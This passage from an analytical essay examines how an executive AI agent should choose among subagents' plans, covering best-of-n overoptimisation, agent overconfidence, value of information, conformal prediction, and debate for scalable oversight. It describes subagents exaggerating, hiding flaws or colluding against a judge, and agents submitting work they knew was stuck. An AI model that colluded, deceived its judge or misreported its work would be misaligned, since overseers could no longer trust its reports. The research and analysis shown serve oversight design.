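- With heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are not so rare, a very high score is most likely a huge mistake. The true value eventually falls back to that of a random option.

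The judge's errors may also depend on how good the option is. If the judge is least accurate on bad options, best-of-n can do worse than a random choice, even when the errors are normally distributed. This is a concern for written plans, since a vague plan is often both worse than a detailed one and harder to score. In one simulation where best-of-n did worse than a random choice, the judge still put 83% of pairs in the right order.

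### How far best-of-n can move from the original model

Best-of-n does have a built-in limit, because it can only return something the model has written. A standard way to measure the difference between the chosen outputs and ordinary single outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If no scores tie, the chosen output's percentile u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, whereas a single output's percentile has density 1. This gives

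```
divergence = average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹)
           = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)
           = log n − (n − 1)/n          because log u averages −1/n
```

This figure is an upper bound when the model can produce the same output more than once. It is 1.40 for 10 options and 3.62 for 100, and each further tenfold increase in the number of options adds about 2.3.

Choosing among n outputs can make any particular kind of output at most n times as likely. If a subagent writes a plan that would destroy data once in 1,000 attempts, an executive choosing among 10 attempts picks such a plan at most 1% of the time, even if its judge always ranks such plans first. With 1,000 attempts, the executive could pick one up to 63% of the time. Having only a few options therefore gives the executive some protection against its judge's worst mistakes, as long as the subagent rarely writes bad plans.

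### Ways to avoid the decline

Khalaf and colleagues propose ways to limit how strongly the choice depends on the score. Soft best-of-n picks option i with probability proportional to e^(λ × score of i). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 5, options scoring 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 have a 69%, 25% and 6% chance of being picked. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of options at random around a chosen average, then picks the one with the highest score. Its main advantage is mathematical, since it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a higher score and a smaller change from the original model.

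An algorithm called HedgeTune tunes each method's setting using examples with known true values. In a test with 60,000 answers to one request, the researchers made the scores misleading for only the top 5%. With about 50 or more options, soft best-of-n with the right setting gave a true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, suggest a simpler method that draws n options and returns a random one from the top n/M (rounded up) by score. With n = 80 and M = 8, it picks from the top ten. If the judge wrongly orders a share ε of pairs, their upper limit on the loss from ordinary best-of-n includes a term that grows roughly as n × ε, so the guarantee weakens as n grows. The corresponding terms for the new method are M × ε + 1/n, which don't increase with n.

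In the example with 5% worthless plans, this rule with M = 4 gives an average true value of about 0.72 when n is large, compared with best-of-n's peak of 0.65. But with M = 20 the rule picks only from the top 5%, which are all worthless. M therefore needs tuning, just as n does. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where a decline isn't a concern. With only three options, the rule with M = 4 is the same as ordinary best-of-n.

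Their guarantee also covers how often the result beats a typical output, not its average value, so a plan that loses the customer records counts the same as one slightly worse than usual. That may be fine for comparing chatbot answers, but the difference matters a great deal when an executive is choosing a migration plan.

### Detecting the problem beforehand

A developer can check whether a judge's top scores are trustworthy before deciding how many options to collect. Gui and colleagues take tasks with known outcomes, rank 32 attempts at each task by the judge's score, and compare the success rate of the top four with that of all 32. If the top four do worse, the highest scores are misleading. Gui and colleagues then use half the data to pick a maximum number of options and the other half to test that limit.

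The test covered 65 combinations of a reward model and a task. The top four options did worse than average in only six combinations, all of them coding tasks. In one of these six, accuracy peaked at two options and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. In three others, any selection at all lowered accuracy, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of those three reward models had 340 billion parameters, so this can happen even with a large model. Limiting the number of options raised accuracy by about 9 points on average in the six bad cases, but by less than 1 point across all 65.

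The test of the top scores predicted where a limit would help about as well as plain ranking accuracy did, but it also shows how many options are safe. Both measures require tasks with known answers, which a company is much more likely to have for code than for migration plans. All six failures were in code, which is somewhat reassuring because an executive can often run tests on code instead of trusting a reward model.

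### Subagents' confidence in their own work

A subagent can send an estimate of its own chance of success along with its plan. This takes little extra work and would be very useful if the estimate were accurate.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of large software repairs. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, partway through, and after seeing the finished repair. It could read the code but couldn't run tests.

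| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Success rated above failure, estimates made before | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Success rated above failure, estimates made afterwards | 58% | 51% | 55% |

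The last two rows give the chance that a random successful attempt received a higher estimate than a random failed one, where guessing would give 50%. Looking at the finished repair didn't improve the estimates and may have made them worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the agent from how hard the task is. Claude's estimates fell during the work in 97% of runs, but by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed, so the drop didn't help predict which runs would fail.

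No experiment seems to have tested an executive that picks the most confident subagent, but these figures suggest that it would gain little. With two independent attempts by GPT-5.2-Codex, at least one is right 58% of the time. A random choice between them would be right 35% of the time, and choosing the more confident one would be right about 39% of the time. The 39% is probably optimistic, because the table's figure for confidence (also 58%) comes from comparing attempts at different tasks, where an agent can get some credit for noticing that a task is easy. Landesberg's judge was likewise much worse at comparing answers to the same request.

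When subagents run on different models, choosing the most confident one could be worse than choosing at random. Gemini, for example, had the highest average estimate of its own success after doing the work, but the lowest success rate. If subagents also prefer their own plans to win, choosing by confidence gives them a reason to exaggerate.

Shrinking the estimates can make them right on average, but it doesn't help the executive tell good attempts from bad ones. The executive can learn from past results that a 73% estimate from GPT-5.2-Codex corresponds to a real figure of about 35%, and use 35% when deciding whether to accept any attempt.

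Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of checking that the repair is correct reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a faulty one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would drop the new field, and gave the repair a 25% chance. The bug-hunting prompt also raised the chance of rating a correct repair above a faulty one to 64% for Claude and 57% for Gemini, but slightly lowered it for GPT. With only 100 tasks, none of these changes is statistically reliable. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per repair, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. All three models date from late 2025, so newer ones may judge their own work more accurately.

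### The plan chosen and the plan carried out

Even a perfect score for a plan can be too high if the agent doing the work doesn't follow the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models write a plan for each task, then gave the plan to an ordinary agent that decides on one action at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the steps in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between.

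According to the paper's summary, only 22% to 45% of runs in household tasks, web browsing and software repair kept the plan's structure. The detailed results vary more, with a low of 12% for one model on software repair and a range of 42% to 68% on a second set of web tasks. Agents kept to longer plans much less often, and a careful plan for moving a database could easily have thirty steps. In the household tasks, agents kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and none with more than ten.

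These percentages are rough. The program agreed only weakly with two human checkers, who agreed just as weakly with each other. The test is also strict, since one missing step counts as a failure. And an agent is sometimes right to leave the plan, for example when the plan depends on streaming changes from the old server and the agent finds that the server's software can't do that.

An executive should score a plan by what is likely to happen once work starts. Suppose the live-copy plan is worth 10 if the agent follows it and 4 if it doesn't, and the agent follows it 35% of the time. Its expected value is 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 4 = 6.1. A shorter plan that is worth 8 if followed and 5 if not, and that the agent follows 70% of the time, has an expected value of 7.1. The executive should prefer the shorter plan, even though the longer one is worth more if followed.

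Oota and colleagues also had a judging model grade the plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3. The grades were almost unrelated to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. Part of the reason may be that most plans got high grades, which left little variation that could track success. But when an ordinary agent received DeepSeek-V4's plans, they averaged 2.84 and succeeded only 48% of the time.

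Success improved when software enforced the plan. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 84% with a program that split the task into subgoals and handed them out in order. The paper's headline figure of 92% comes from a different program, which carried out several plans and had a judge pick the best result. Because that program gets more attempts, comparing it with a single run isn't fair. It did worse than the subgoal program for the smallest model, and on software repair for all three models. An executive that can't carry out every plan can still use ordinary code to release the chosen plan's steps in order, checking each result before releasing the next step.

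## When the executive should ask for more information

An executive that doubts a score can find out more before acting on it, for instance by checking whether the old database server can send out its changes. Checks take time and money, so they are worth making only if the result could lead to a better choice.

### What the executive can ask for

The executive can make five kinds of request:

| Request | Example from the database move | Main weakness |
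|---|---|---|
| Details of an option | Ask the second subagent how its plan handles a lost connection | The proposer may favour its own plan |
| A test run | Try the copying script on part of the database | Takes a lot of work, and a small test can miss faults that appear at full size |
| A second opinion | Have another model review the live-copy plan | The second model may share the first one's mistakes |
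| Further options | Request three more plans | The new plans may resemble the old ones |
| A ruling from the user | Ask whether twenty minutes offline would be acceptable | Takes up a person's time, and the work may have to wait |

The executive can't always substitute one kind of request for another. For example, only the company can say how long an interruption it will tolerate, but a short test is a more reliable way to find out what the server's software can do than asking the company's managers.

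### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a piece of information arrives instead of before:

```
value of information =
    average, over the possible answers, of the expected value
    of the option that is best given that answer
  − expected value of the option that is best now
```

The executive's options include rejecting every plan. The value of more information can't be negative if the executive interprets the answer correctly, but it can easily be too small to justify asking.

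Suppose the company drops its ten-minute limit, so the Sunday shutdown (plan A) becomes acceptable and is worth 60 points for certain. The live copy (plan B) is worth 100 points if the old server can send out its changes and 20 if it can't, because much of the work would then be wasted. The probability that it can is 0.4.

Without more information, B averages 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, so the executive picks A and gets 60. With perfect information, it would pick B when B is good and A when B is bad, for an average of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. Perfect information is therefore worth 76 − 60 = 16.

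Now suppose the executive can get a report on B that is right 80% of the time, whether B is good or bad. It picks B if the report is favourable and A otherwise:

```
B is good, report favourable:    0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32,  executive gets 100
B is bad, report favourable:     0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12,  executive gets 20
report unfavourable:             0.56,              executive gets 60

average = 0.32 × 100 + 0.12 × 20 + 0.56 × 60 = 68
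```

The report is worth up to 8. A report that is right with probability q is worth 40q − 24 here, or nothing if it is right 60% of the time or less. Such a report would still give the executive some information about B, but not enough to make B the better choice.

A report from B's own proposer is also worth nothing if the proposer always says that B is good. An executive that believes it picks B every time and averages 52, which is 8 less than if it hadn't asked. A proposer that exaggerates only sometimes can still be useful. If it always praises B when B is good, and half the time when B is bad, the executive averages 64, so the report is worth 4. The executive learns most when the proposer says that its plan won't work. Instead of a verdict, the executive can also ask for evidence, such as the server's own list of its settings.

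The value of information about one option depends heavily on the alternatives. Perfect information about B would be worth 19.2 if A were worth 52, the same as B's average, but only 2 if A were worth 95. The executive is equally unsure about B in both cases, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask for more information.

All of this depends on the executive's estimate of B's chances, and agents tend to be overconfident. If the executive believes that B is 95% likely to be good, it will value a perfect test at 0.05 × 40 = 2. If the test costs 4, the executive skips it and picks B, which actually averages 52. With the test, it would have averaged 76 − 4 = 72. The mistaken estimate makes B look like the best plan and makes the test look like it isn't worth the cost.

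### Which option to inspect first

When several options are uncertain, the executive has to decide which to inspect first and when to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem in which a searcher faces several closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward and costs a known amount to open. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and, after stopping, keeps the best reward found.

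Weitzman gave each box an index, which he called its reservation price. It is the size of a guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking that reward and opening the box. If opening the box takes no time, the index solves

```
cost of opening = average of max(reward − index, 0)
```

The searcher should next open the closed box with the highest index, and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the index of every closed box. If inspecting plan B reduces the payoff by 4, then 4 = 0.4 × (100 − index), so B's index is 90. Plan A is worth only 60, so the executive should inspect B before choosing A.

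B's index would still be 90 if its bad outcome were worth 0 instead of 20. The executive inspects B in case it turns out to be very good, and can fall back on A if it doesn't. An executive following the rule will therefore often inspect a risky option before a dependable one.

In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, the version of the formula that allows for delay gives the second technology an index of about 58 and the first about 56. The company should therefore start with the second, even though the first looks better by every usual standard, including average savings. Starting with the second raises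 expected profit only slightly, from 55.9 to 56.3.

Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. The rewards must be independent, so inspecting one option can't reveal anything about another. Two migration plans that both rely on the old server's software would break this condition. A test that answers a question about both plans deserves a higher priority than the rule gives it. The rule also doesn't cover inspecting several options at once, or a limit on how many the searcher can inspect.

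Another assumption is that the searcher can't take a box unopened. An executive often can choose a plan without testing it, and Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied what changes in that case. With one uncertain option and one known alternative, there are two cut-offs. The upper one is Weitzman's index. The lower one solves

```
cost of inspection = average of max(cut-off − value, 0)
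```

For plan B this gives 4 = 0.6 × (cut-off − 20), so the cut-off is about 27. The executive should pick B untested if A is worth less than 27, test B if A is worth between 27 and 90, and pick A without testing B if A is worth more than 90.

With more options, the best order can differ from Weitzman's. In Doval's example, a student is choosing between two schools, and each visit costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Under Weitzman's rule, the student visits A first and averages 2.56 after costs. If the student instead visits B first, and accepts A without a visit when B is worth 0, the average is 2.63. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that finding the best policy for this kind of problem is NP-hard, which means there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The gain in Doval's example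 is less than 3%, so Weitzman's rule is probably a reasonable approximation for many executives.

### When to stop collecting options

Asking for another option is also like opening a box. If every option comes from the same model at the same cost, all the boxes have the same index, and the executive should keep asking until an option scores above that index.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each option requested takes 0.005 off the final score. The index is then 0.9, the solution to (1 − index)²/2 = 0.005. An executive that stops at the first option scoring at least 0.9 needs 10 options on average, and the option it chooses scores 0.95 on average before deductions. Best-of-n would need 19 options to reach the same average because it keeps requesting options after it has found a good one.

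In practice, the executive doesn't know the spread of scores beforehand. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) describes a method that estimates it while sampling. After a minimum number of answers, the method fits a curve to the upper half of the scores and calculates a deliberately high estimate of the index to avoid stopping too early. It stops when the best answer's score passes that estimate. Raw scores aren't comparable across requests, so the method first converts them into a rough probability that a user would accept the answer.

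The experiment used 200 requests, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. The method matched the quality of best-of-n, as measured by the reward model's score, with 15% to 35% fewer answers. If a judge gives its highest scores to worthless plans, the method will stop as soon as it finds one. *BEACON* (2025) uses a similar stopping rule, based on Bayesian estimates that it updates as scores arrive.

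Collecting options one at a time is slow. If each subagent needs an hour to write a plan, ten plans take ten hours in sequence and one hour in parallel. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a compromise with at most two batches. After the first batch, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that the best one so far beats. A second batch of N answers raises that share, on average, by

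```
gain = (1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1)) / (N + 1)
```

The gain from eight more answers is 0.29 if u is 0.6 but only 0.03 if u is 0.9. If the penalty for requesting the second batch is equivalent to 0.1, including the wait, the batch is worth requesting only in the first case. The method predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, so it accepts a worse answer when the system is slow.

In simulations, the method reached the same scores as best-of-n with less combined computing and waiting. Using the measured delay helped most when delays varied a lot and the first batch's delay predicted the second's well. The simulations gave the method the exact expected delay of the second batch, which a real executive would have to estimate.

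### Asking when more than one option remains

Calculating the value of information requires probabilities and values that the executive may not have. A simpler method is to rule out the options that are very unlikely to be right and ask for more information if more than one remains. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot system called KnowNo that does this. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

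KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives a probability to each letter.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a certain threshold.
4. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold using past cases with known answers. Suppose there are 99 such cases and the acceptable error rate is 10%. The software lists the probability that the model gave to the right option in each case, and takes the tenth lowest as the threshold. If the new case is like the old ones, the probability the model gives to its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it falls below the threshold at most 10% of the time.

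Suppose the threshold is 0.15. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.70 and the metal bowl 0.20, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues set the threshold using the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step of each past task. Robots using KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than those using other methods. *LBAP* (2024) also checks whether each action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to the real chance of success.

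The guarantee has four main conditions:

- The new tasks must come from the same mix as the past cases.
- The person who helps must answer correctly.
- In the basic version, only one option can be right, though Ren and colleagues also give an extension for several.
- The error rate is an average over tasks, so it can be much higher for one type of task than another.

The first condition may not hold for a company whose next migration is unlike its previous ones. *Green SARC* (2026), a study of controlling the costs of AI agents, set a threshold using short conversations and then applied it to long ones. In conformal prediction, coverage is the share of cases in which the true answer falls within the range the method allows. The target was 90%, but actual coverage was 98.8% because the threshold was too strict for the long conversations, and it rejected work unnecessarily. Updating the threshold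 as results came in restored 90% coverage, but an executive can do this only if it soon learns which options were right. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one.

Even when the 10% limit holds across all tasks, the error rate can be higher on those where the executive doesn't ask for more information. If it asks on 60 of 100 tasks and makes ten errors, all on the other 40, a quarter of its unaided decisions are wrong. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses conformal calibration to decide whether a model should answer or abstain. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control the error rate among only the answers the model gives. For an executive that acts without a person watching,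 the error rate among unaided decisions matters more than the rate across all tasks.

Conformal prediction also does not account for what is at stake. If two plans remain and both would work well, asking a person to choose between them gains almost nothing. A single remaining plan may still need a check. If it has a 5% chance of destroying records worth 1,000 points, a perfect test that uses 4 points would prevent an expected loss of 50. The method is most useful for instructions that have one intended meaning, like the one about the bowl, and less useful for choosing among plans of different quality.

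### Whether agents know when to ask

Most tests of AI agents give them all the information they need, so they gain nothing by asking for more. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, presents a test in which agents have to ask. It has 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions, each with three to five necessary facts removed or obscured. One database question refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Other tasks have ambiguous or contradictory requirements.

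The agents could put questions to a simulated person, which was a language model with a list of the missing facts. It answered questions that addressed one of these facts and replied that any other question was irrelevant. An agent needed all the missing facts to complete the task and couldn't realistically guess them. Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work.

A task counts as solved in the table below if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

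| Task and model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| **Programming** | | | | |
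| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop is large partly because the test is strict. An agent that finds each of four gaps with probability 0.61, independently of the others, finds all four only 14% of the time. But even counting gaps individually, no model asked about more than 37% of them in the programming tasks.

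The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, and they carried on with wrong assumptions. Gemini found many of the gaps in the database questions but asked broad or badly aimed questions. Claude was more likely to recognise that it was stuck, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it recognised this and submitted its work anyway.

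Claude found only 11% of the gaps when it could read the database questions but couldn't explore the databases, compared with 61% when it could explore them. An executive that reads finished plans is in a similar position, because the subagents do the exploring. If a subagent fills a gap with a guess and doesn't mention it, the executive may never know to ask about it. The brief in the database example already includes a request for the facts each plan depends on, and it should also include one for any questions the subagent couldn't answer.

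Training seems to help. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also earned a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database questions also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. However, there were only 30 test tasks of each type. The frontier models in the table date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more readily.

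### Asking too much

An executive can also waste time with questions. Trinh and colleagues measure both failures with a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision (here, the share of questions that are relevant) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent asks about):

```
Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its score is 14.5%. The formula stops agents from scoring well by asking about everything, but it weights every question and every gap equally. If a question takes a person ten seconds and a wrong guess wastes a day, an agent with a precision of 20% may be asking about the right amount. Every task in the test has gaps, so the test doesn't measure how often the agents would ask when they already had everything they needed.

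The executive may be especially tempted to request too many opinions from other models, because they take little effort to get and it can always ask for one more. In the example with plans A and B, after an unfavourable first report, A is so far ahead that a second report alone can't change the choice. After a favourable first report, a second independent one is worth about 2.9, because an unfavourable answer would make the executive switch back to A. After two favourable reports, a third alone can't change the choice.

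Suppose each report deducts 2 points from the executive's score, and the executive stops requesting reports when unfavourable ones outnumber favourable ones by one, or when favourable ones lead by two. On average, it then requests 1.7 reports and scores 67.6 points after deductions, compared with 66 if it always requests exactly one report and 60 if it requests none. The calculation assumes that errors in the reports are independent, so extra reports from the same model may be much less useful.

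An executive that counts a penalty for each question will usually stop asking on its own, but it can still set the penalty too low or overestimate how much an answer will help. One question can also lead to another, much as impasses in Soar could nest without end. Ordinary code can enforce a deadline and a limit on the number of rounds, and specify in advance what happens when either is reached. If the user doesn't reply in time, the executive could choose a plan that is easy to undo, such as the Sunday shutdown, or make no change.

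It also helps to send the user several questions together, so that they are interrupted less often. But agents in the HiL-Bench tasks discovered most gaps in their information only as they worked, so a list of questions sent at the start would miss many of them. A practical compromise is to send one list after the subagents have explored the problem and before any of them does work that would take a lot of effort to redo.

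## Comparison with debate

An executive with two rival plans could let their proposers argue about them before it chooses. AI researchers use the word "debate" for this method, in which the agents are opponents and a judge decides. They also use it for a method in which several models look for an answer together, often without a judge, and revise their answers until they agree or take a vote. Here, "debate" means the first method and "discussion" the second.

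### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems for tasks that people can't judge unaided. The game has five steps:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
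5. One agent's win is the other's loss.

In the paper's example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second Bali, and the judge initially prefers Bali. The first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

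If the game stopped after the two answers, the judge would be doing much the same thing as an executive choosing between two options. In the later turns, the agents discuss the passport, which the judge had forgotten and the agent proposing Bali had no reason to mention.

| | Executive selection | Debate | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the answers | Each subagent, usually without seeing the others' | Each debater at the start; in many experiments, the researchers | Each agent at first, but it can switch |
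| Do the agents attack each other's answers? | Usually not | Yes, in turns | They read them and may object or adopt them |
| Reward | Depends on the subagent's training or instructions | One side wins what the other loses | Usually none for winning |
| What the judge learns | Each plan and its author's case for it | Also the flaws that the rival found | The final answers, if there is a judge |
| Can the judge reject everything? | Yes | Not in the basic game | Not usually |

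Debate also has a different purpose. Irving and colleagues intended it to train agents, which could then answer without debating, whereas an executive needs help with its current decision.

### Why opposed rewards should expose flaws

Suppose the subagent that proposes the live copy of the database has information that the old server tends to drop its connection under heavy load. Including this would make its plan less likely to win, so the subagent may leave it out. In a debate, a rival would improve its own chances by reporting the problem. The same is true under plain selection, since only one plan can win, but there the rival never sees the live-copy plan and so can't object to it.

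Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent that expects a capable opponent does best by being honest. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the same assumption and asks whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

A mathematical argument suggests that debate can settle harder problems than choosing among finished options can. An executive choosing among finished options relies on checking answers it could not find itself, which is enough to handle the problems that computer scientists call NP. Irving and colleagues showed that a debate between perfect players, with enough turns, would let a judge with the same limited computing time settle any problem in PSPACE. This class covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it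 takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

The paper's example is counting prime numbers, but the method also works on a copied database. Suppose a debater claims that exactly 3,000 of the 1,048,576 records in a trial copy are damaged, and the judge has time to inspect only one record.

1. The debater states how many damaged records are in each half of the database.
2. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to 3,000.
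3. If the total is false, the number for at least one half must be false. The opponent picks that half, and the debater has to split its number in the same way.
4. After 20 splits a single record remains, and the judge inspects it.

A debater with the right total can't lose if all its statements are true, and any opponent that has the true counts will beat a debater with a wrong total.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on a much simpler task. Two programs saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the program arguing for a wrong digit didn't have to name one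 at the start and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. An executive can likewise require every subagent to commit to a plan before the criticism starts. However, unlike the debaters, who couldn't misreport a pixel, subagents can lie about facts such as the state of a server.

### Where the argument can fail

The opponent may know that a claim is false without knowing where the error is. In the counting example, suppose only one half is wrong at each split and the opponent has to guess which. The opponent then reaches the false record with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, so the liar almost always wins. This resembles the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which an argument is persuasive but too hard to evaluate.

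*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that for some problems, the side with the right answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited. But the theorem applies only when the judge has a formal procedure to follow, and nobody has one for choosing a migration plan.

The judge may be unable to assess an argument even when the opponent can refute it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, which ends with the judge checking one small inference full of terms it doesn't know. They admit that this should make readers uneasy. A judge may also hold a false belief that no reply will change, or find the dishonest debater more persuasive. Their suggested remedies include taking the majority verdict of several judges and finding out which questions people judge badly.

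Debate is also harder to apply to a choice between plans. A debater can win by exposing one flaw in an opponent's argument, but nearly every plan has some flaw, so the executive has to weigh cost, delay and risk against one another. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition. An executive could therefore set out a points scale in its brief and let the subagents dispute individual scores.

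The debating subagents might also collude, and they have a reason to if the executive can reject both plans. Suppose both plans have a hidden flaw, and each subagent gets a reward of 1 if the executive chooses its plan and 0 otherwise. Each cell in the table gives subagent 1's expected reward, then subagent 2's.

| | Subagent 2 stays silent | Subagent 2 exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Subagent 1 stays silent** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
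| **Subagent 1 exposes the flaw** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, exposing the rival's flaw is never worse than staying silent. If the two meet repeatedly, though, a truce can last in the same way as the vendors' turn-taking, provided the discount factor here is at least 0.5.

Giving each subagent 0.5 after a rejection would remove this temptation. Their rewards would then always add up to 1, so no agreement could benefit both. However, a subagent would get some reward for a bad plan. Also, no reward scheme can turn agents into opponents if they want each other to succeed, as the agents in the July 2026 incident apparently did.

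### Debate against simpler methods

The experiments below all use existing models instructed to argue, not models trained through debate. They are therefore weak evidence about Irving and colleagues' proposal, but they are fairly close to an executive agent system, which would also prompt existing models.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad comparison of debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, and with a judge that answers alone. The comparison used nine sets of 128 questions, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. In debate, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge was the same model or a weaker one.

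Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. That is a low bar, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with a judge answering alone was less favourable:

- When only the debaters could read the article that a question was about, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Letting the judge read the article itself worked better still.
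- When debaters and judge had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge and of Gemini Pro 1.5.

Debate may therefore have helped mainly by giving the judge facts it couldn't otherwise see. This is still useful to an executive, which often receives only a summary of what its subagents found.

Going from one round to three made no significant difference. Letting each debater write four arguments and submit the most persuasive made no significant difference either, although it seemed to make the debaters better at winning.

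Kenton and colleagues also looked at only the cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases, a consultant convinced the judge about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. The losses can easily outweigh the gains. On the text questions without a hidden article, the model's own choice was right 84% of the time, so a judge that always accepted it would score 84%. Rejecting half the wrong answers would add 8 points, but rejecting about one in ten of the right answers would cancel that gain.

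Those models are now several generations old, but that matters less if the pattern holds as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested this with 13 models, each playing both judge and debater. More capable models were better judges on three of four sets of questions, but they were not better at winning debates. This is encouraging because it suggests that a judge doesn't become easier to fool as the debaters improve.

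However, Engels and colleagues estimated from the fitted trends that debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, when the debaters were 400 Elo points above the judge in general ability. At that gap, the stronger player normally wins about 91% of games. The study used only 20 questions from each set and assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, which the researchers warn more advanced agents might not do.

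### One critic and one answer

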